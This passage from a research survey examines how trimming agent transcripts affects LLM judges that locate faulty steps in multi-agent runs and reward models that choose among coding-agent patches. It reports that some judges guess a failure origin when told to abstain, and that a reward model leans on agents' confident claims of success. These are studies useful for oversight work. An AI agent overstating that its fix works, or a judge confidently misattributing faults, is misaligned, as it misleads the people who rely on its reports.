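| Tool data, the final comparison and the failure status | 0% |

Qwen found the faulty step in 40.3% of runs when given the full record, but in at least 86.1% when given only the four kinds of evidence in the fifth row. Zhu and Pu suggest that details from later in the run can lead a model to pick a later event.

Tool calls can still be necessary for finding the faulty step. These records store the choice of reference in its own field, so it stays visible when the tool inputs are gone. In an ordinary transcript, the choice may appear only in a tool call's arguments or in the agent's reasoning, so cutting those would also remove the choice.

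Some loss was certain once the choice was hidden, because the two runs in each pair then looked identical. Suppose that $k$ faulty runs share the view $v$ but have different origins $o_1, \dots, o_k$. If the judge names origin $o_j$ with probability $q(o_j \mid v)$, its average accuracy over these runs is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q(o_j \mid v) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. No judge could average more than 50% on the pairs. The actual result was 0%, worse than random guessing, because 98.1% of the answers named the step where the system looked up the wrong reference. The missing evidence rules out high accuracy, and the judges' preference for visible symptoms accounts for the rest of the loss.

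A small test with a different fault gave a similar result. In five groups of five faulty runs, one component accepted evidence it should have checked against other evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right step in 92% of runs with the full record and in none with the decision hidden, when the limit was 20%.

### Whether judges abstain or guess

Zhu and Pu also tested whether judges abstain when the record doesn't identify the origin. They prepared 72 pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical to the judge, so naming a single origin was always a guess. They instructed the judge to report insufficient evidence unless the record pointed to a single origin. In a second prompt, they also instructed it to rule out the alternatives before answering. The last column shows how often the judges abstained on records that did identify the origin.

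| Judge | Guesses, basic prompt | Guesses, ruling out alternatives | Needless abstentions, basic → second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

These figures come from records that still contained most kinds of evidence. When Zhu and Pu removed much more, no model named an origin under any prompt, although some of those replies may have been invalid rather than abstentions. The judges seem to answer when the record shows something wrong, even if the problem began elsewhere. A record with one important gap may therefore lead to more false attributions than one that is obviously incomplete.

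The second prompt helped three of the models. Claude improved most clearly. It stopped guessing and almost never abstained unnecessarily. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed less but abstained on a third of the records it could have resolved. An evaluator can't rely on an instruction to abstain without testing it on the particular judge. Sheshanarayana and Goli hid whole steps and found similar differences between models.

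### Why the two losses differ

Step accuracy fell by less than half in TraceElephant but to almost nothing in TelemetrySuffBench, mainly because the thin views in TelemetrySuffBench hid the agent's decision itself. The reduced views in TraceElephant removed the circumstances of the decision, but all of them kept the agent's output, which includes the decision.

The labels also differ. Chen and colleagues had people label the runs with the full record in view, and they define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. This definition relies on information that the reduced views omit. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier responsible for catching such errors misses it, the label goes to the verifier. Who was responsible for checking is probably recorded in the prompts or other metadata. A judge without them might name the invented fact, a sensible answer that would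 count as wrong. *LongRCA Bench*, by contrast, excludes steps that merely pass on an existing error.

So part of the 13-point loss may come from not knowing each agent's role. That matters to a developer who wants to know which safeguard failed, but the figure could overstate the harm for someone who only wants to find the first mistake. Relabeling the same runs from their outputs alone would show how much of the loss depends on the definition, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this.

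TraceElephant offers a rough comparison with Who&When, whose logs also lack inputs. On Who&When, GPT-4o's agent accuracy was 51.1% to 54.3% and its step accuracy was 12.5% to 13.5%, close to the 51% and 16% it reached with only the outputs in TraceElephant. TraceElephant also reports that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When from the outputs. A careful reader might be able to trace many of the others, so missing inputs can't explain most of the judge's errors.

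Errors in human labels could also make the loss look smaller. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, and the judge's answers rarely matched the wrong labels, both scores would fall by about a tenth. The gap between them in points would shrink by the same proportion, but the relative gain would stay the same.

Zhu and Pu avoid these problems because their program planted each fault and recorded its position, so the labels are exact and don't depend on anyone's reading of the record. But they designed the faults so that the wrong choice looked valid and both runs in a pair had the same consequences. Ordinary mistakes often leave other clues, such as an error message soon afterwards, so the near-total loss is a worst case for this kind of cut, not an estimate for typical logs.

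Zhu and Pu also tested 218 of the TraceElephant runs, whose failures arose naturally. With the fuller view, the five models named the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs and the right component in 16.1% to 41.7%. With all contents blanked out, every model scored zero on both. The test may understate the value of a full record, because even in the fuller view Zhu and Pu had cut each request to 3,000 characters by removing its middle. The zero for components is also suspicious, because always naming the component that fails most often should be right some of the time. The models may have abstained or given invalid answers.

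Less drastic cuts lower accuracy less. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), randomly masking 20% of the text fields lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 4.7 points with the paper's own method, which also uses the structure of the run.

### Compact records and complete ones

In some tests, a model diagnosed faults as well from a much shorter record as from the original. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as slow tools and misdirected requests into five multi-agent systems. Their compact view has one line per operation, showing its duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the type of fault correctly in 24.8% of faulty runs with this view and in 21.6% with the raw record. Judging all 275 runs cost $1.91 with the compact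 view and $16.45 with the raw record.

This doesn't show that the compact view preserves everything a good judge would need. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, so the judge had little accuracy to lose. It also changed nearly half of its first choices when the researchers repeated the test, although its overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison covers only the type of fault. With the compact view, the judge named the responsible component in 31% of the runs that had one, but the paper gives no matching figure for the raw record.

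Some faults are invisible even in the raw log. When a safety check wrongly approves a request, the log contains the same "pass" as it would for a correct approval. Showing the judge a normal run of the same task helped with some faults. For example, Qwen3-14B listed an oversized response among its top three guesses 55 percentage points more often. The normal run didn't help with wrongly approved requests because it also contained a pass. A judge would need the policy behind the check to see the error.

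A judge can still blame the wrong step when it has access to the complete record. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete records with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Its F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 when they repeatedly prompted it to look for evidence it hadn't yet read.

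## Reward models for coding agents: short windows and missing parts

When a coding agent fixes a bug, it produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. Good tests are the most direct way to check a patch, but many projects lack them, so developers train reward models that read the agent's transcript and estimate the chance that the patch works. They use these estimates to choose among several attempts at a task or to reward an agent in training. Coding transcripts are long, and several early reward models could read only about 32,000 tokens.

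### How a score selects an attempt

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer YES or NO when asked whether an agent had resolved the user's request. The model reads the bug report and the log of actions and tool outputs. Later reward models also receive the patch as a separate item. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log probabilities that the model assigns to YES and NO, the score is

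$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}}$$

The evaluator has the agent attempt a task $k$ times and keeps the attempt with the highest score. *Best-of-$k$ success* is the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt passes the hidden tests. Its upper limit is *pass@$k$*, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt passes.

Pan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real GitHub issues. Their agent solved 20.6% of the tasks with one attempt. With 16 attempts per task, at least one attempt succeeded on 42.8% of the tasks (pass@16), and the attempt chosen by the reward model succeeded on 32.0% (best-of-16). Selection with the reward model therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

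### Scoring without the transcript or the reasoning

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the input a reward model needs. They trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model on each version of the input and had each model choose among 26 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task.

| Input | Accuracy on single runs | Best-of-26 success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and transcript | 71.82% | 42.8% |
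| Patch and transcript without the agent's reasoning | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch alone | 68.01% | 37.6% |

Each model was trained on the same view of the transcripts that it later judged, so the performance losses show how much the missing text matters to a model that has learned to judge without it. A model trained on full transcripts and then given only patches might do worse.

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a model that rejected every run would score about 66% on runs with the agent's single-attempt success rate of 34.4%. For best-of-26 success, the baseline is roughly 34%, the result of choosing a run at random. The full view gained about eight points over that baseline and the patch alone about three, out of a possible 30.

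Removing the reasoning lowered best-of-26 success by 1.4 points, a net loss of seven tasks, which could easily be chance. The patch-only model lost 26 tasks, which is harder to explain by the choice of tasks, although retraining the models might also change the result.

The paper's source contains a commented-out draft of the table with more views. One omits the messages labeled "user", which in these logs are mostly tool outputs. The model using this view reached 70.2% accuracy and 43.2% best-of-26 success, so removing most of the tool outputs apparently did not make selection worse. Jain and colleagues left this row out of the published table, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

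### Confident statements as evidence

Jain and colleagues conclude that their reward model relies heavily on the agent's own statements. They examined a case where the model wrongly approved a fix to the mathematics library SymPy, and looked at which parts of the transcript received the most attention (the weight a model gives each piece of text). The top two passages were the agent's announcement that the fix worked and a closing list of claims, including that it had handled the edge cases.

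Such statements can help on average and still mislead in particular cases. Suppose 35 of 100 attempts succeed, and the agent sounds confident in 30 of the successes and 30 of the 65 failures. A confident attempt then succeeds half the time, and any other attempt one time in eight. Choosing attempts with a reward model that scored them only on confidence would raise the success rate from 35% to 50%, but the model would give 30 failures the same high score as 30 successes. If every task had this mix, sampling more attempts would not raise the success rate above 50%.

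The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the reward model relies on tone. Jain and colleagues argue that the patch alone determines whether a fix is correct, so a model that does better with the transcript must be using other cues. But their reward model can't run the patch or open the rest of the code, and the transcript shows some of that code and the results of the agent's tests. In the SymPy case, a longer list of high-attention passages includes output from a test script that printed "SUCCESS". This gave the model some real evidence, though the agent had written the test itself.

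Adding new evidence helped more than any of the views did. When Jain and colleagues combined the scores with the results of existing tests and tests written by a second agent, best-of-26 success rose to 51.0%. *Dockerless* (2026) instead lets the judge explore the code with tools before it scores a patch.

### Runs that don't fit

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a context window of 256,000 tokens in *SWE-RM* and measured the effect of smaller windows. The agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, attempted each of 500 tasks 32 times. Its single-attempt success rate was 67.0%.

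| Window (tokens) | Share of runs the model could score | Best-of-32 success |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

When a run exceeded the window, Shum and colleagues gave it no score and dropped it from the selection instead of truncating it. The table therefore measures the loss from excluding long runs.

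With the smallest window, the model scored only about 80 of the 16,000 runs, so at least 420 tasks had no scored attempt. If those tasks had counted as failures, the success rate would have been at most 16%, so the researchers must have chosen attempts for them in some other way. They don't describe how, but the result is close to that of a single attempt. The first row is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model judges from 16,000 tokens.

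With a 64,000-token window, the model could score 88.3% of the runs but achieved only about half the gain it made with the largest window. Shum and colleagues point out that difficult problems tend to produce long runs, so excluding runs that don't fit the window may remove every correct attempt at a hard task while leaving easy tasks unaffected.

The last row is harder to explain by exclusion alone. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens added about 80 runs but raised success by seven tasks. If exclusion were the only cause, at least seven of those runs must have been correct and outscored every other attempt at their task. That is possible, but Shum and colleagues do not report repeated trials or say whether the same trained model produced every row.

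Truncating long attempts would have different effects from excluding them. Suppose three attempts at a task take 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, and only the longest is correct. A reward model that skips anything over 32,000 tokens can't choose the correct attempt, but it could if the evaluator shortened that attempt's tool outputs and kept the patch. Truncation can also remove a failed test from the transcript, which might lead the model to choose a long, faulty attempt. The losses from truncation could therefore be larger or smaller than the losses from exclusion in the table.

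Pan and colleagues also excluded long runs, but at the training stage. They kept only runs of up to 32,000 tokens, which reduced one set of successful runs from 491 to 443. Between 10% and 25% of the failed runs from the same sampling were over the limit, so the filter probably removed a larger share of failures than of successes. In the test, the agent had to stop after 100 turns or when it filled its own 32,000-token window. Hardly any run could therefore be too long for the reward model, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle longer ones.

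Jain and colleagues also set a maximum of 32,000 tokens when training their reward model. They had capped some of the agent runs in the training data at that length, but they don't report whether they truncated or dropped longer runs in the rest of the training data or in the test data.

### Choosing from the first steps

Yao, Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing truncation in *Before the Rollout Ends* (September 2026). They used the OpenHands Critic, a reward model trained to predict how an unfinished coding run will turn out. For each task, they gave it only the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps of each of eight finished attempts, and it chose one attempt. The table shows the success rate of the chosen attempts on SWE-bench Verified for two agent models.

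| Judge and view | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands Critic, first 20 steps | 57.8% | 64.2% |
| OpenHands Critic, first 40 steps | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| OpenHands Critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| OpenHands Critic, first 80 steps | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| SWE-RM, whole run | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Pass@8 (upper limit) | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The critic was close to random at every length, so these results can't show how much the cut hurt its performance. Yao and colleagues didn't test it on whole runs, and it might have done no better with them. SWE-RM did better on whole runs, but it is a different model with different training. The critic's input may also have been cut a second time, since Shum and colleagues list its window as 32,000 tokens and 80 steps could exceed that.

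Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward, worked much better with only the first 20 steps. A language model compares eight unfinished attempts at a task, writes scoring criteria for that task and scores them all. The agent then finishes the highest-scoring one. With 20 steps, this gave success rates of 64.8% for Nemotron and 68.6% for Qwen. The best judge of finished attempts in the comparison reached 63.4% and 69.4%.

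This result is promising for head-only views, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps are worthless. Only the early judge had lessons from earlier tasks, and the other judge read summaries of the attempts along with their patches. With more steps, the early method scored up to 67.6% and 71.4%, but by then it had repeatedly discarded weak attempts and extended strong ones, so it was choosing from a different set.

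Yao and colleagues suggest that early judging works because agents rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. But early steps leave out a lot. In 500 runs by a smaller Qwen model, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first check of an edit at step 28. Having opened the files that needed changes was only a weak predictor of success, with an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.608.

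They also trained that smaller model with rewards based on the first 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps. On one set of 200 test tasks, the trained agents solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7%, respectively. The improvement fits the idea that a judge needs to see editing and testing, but the step limit also determined how much of each run the agent learned from. They apparently ran the training only once for each limit.

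None of these experiments tests the same coding judge on both truncated and full versions of the same finished runs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) includes a case study in which one judge sees only an agent's possible next actions and another also sees their tool outputs. The two judges disagree about what to do next, but a single case can't show how much accuracy the outputs add.

### Why selection and accuracy can diverge

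Best-of-$k$ success depends only on which attempt at each task gets the highest score. If a cut changes the scores of all attempts at task $x$ by the same amount $b_x$, then

$$\arg\max_i\,(r_{x,i} + b_x) = \arg\max_i\, r_{x,i}$$

and the evaluator chooses the same attempt as before. But some scores may now fall on the wrong side of the pass mark, so accuracy on single runs can drop while selection doesn't change at all.

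Yao and colleagues found that when their judge scored attempts one at a time, its average score rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although the outcomes of the runs were the same. With a pass mark of 0.5, the average run would fail after 10 steps and pass after 100. Comparing attempts after the same number of steps avoids much of this problem, but a token limit cuts attempts at different steps and may favor those with short tool outputs.

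Selection also ignores errors on tasks where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If the attempts are mixed on a share $m$ of the tasks, and the judge improves on random choice by $g$ on those tasks, its gain over the whole set is

$$G = m\,g$$

Gains therefore look larger when measured only on mixed tasks. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 15.9 points from choosing among eight attempts, but only on what it calls the rerankable subset. If that subset made up half of the tasks, the gain over all tasks would be about eight points.

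When agents are strong, choosing among their attempts has little room to improve results. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge chose among three attempts by different models. The attempts succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, at least one succeeded on 84.4% of tasks, and the judge's choice succeeded on 78.2%. If cutting the transcripts removed a quarter of the judge's 2.1-point gain, success would fall by only about half a point, or two or three tasks out of 500.

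The reverse can happen because a single scoring error may decide a task. If a cut leads the judge to give one failed attempt out of 32 the highest score, the evaluator ends up with a failed patch, even if the judge is right about the other 31.

Measures that pool all runs can also miss a decline in a reward model's ability to pick the best run for a task. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with an older reward model by Pan and colleagues on 16,000 runs by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash. The areas under the ROC curve were almost equal, at 0.783 for SWE-RM and 0.776 for the older model. But when the reward models chose one of 32 runs for each task, the success rate was 62.0% with SWE-RM and 51.2% with the older model, slightly below the agent's 51.6% with a single attempt.

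At most about 0.2% of the pairs of runs used to calculate the area under the curve come from the same task. A model could therefore score well by recognizing easy tasks, even if it couldn't tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Even a reward model that saw only the bug report might have an area above 0.5, but it would choose among attempts at random. The older model's 32,000-token window may also have made it worse at choosing among attempts, but Shum and colleagues don't explain how it handled longer runs.

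Best-of-$k$ success is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work in training, where every score affects what the agent learns. Shum and colleagues trained agents with two reward models that had improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Their areas under the curve were 0.764 and 0.669, and the second model's scores matched actual success rates less closely. Training went smoothly with the first model and collapsed with the second. Both models could read 256,000 tokens, so window length didn't cause the difference, but a best-of-$k$ test could miss truncation that damaged scores in the same way.
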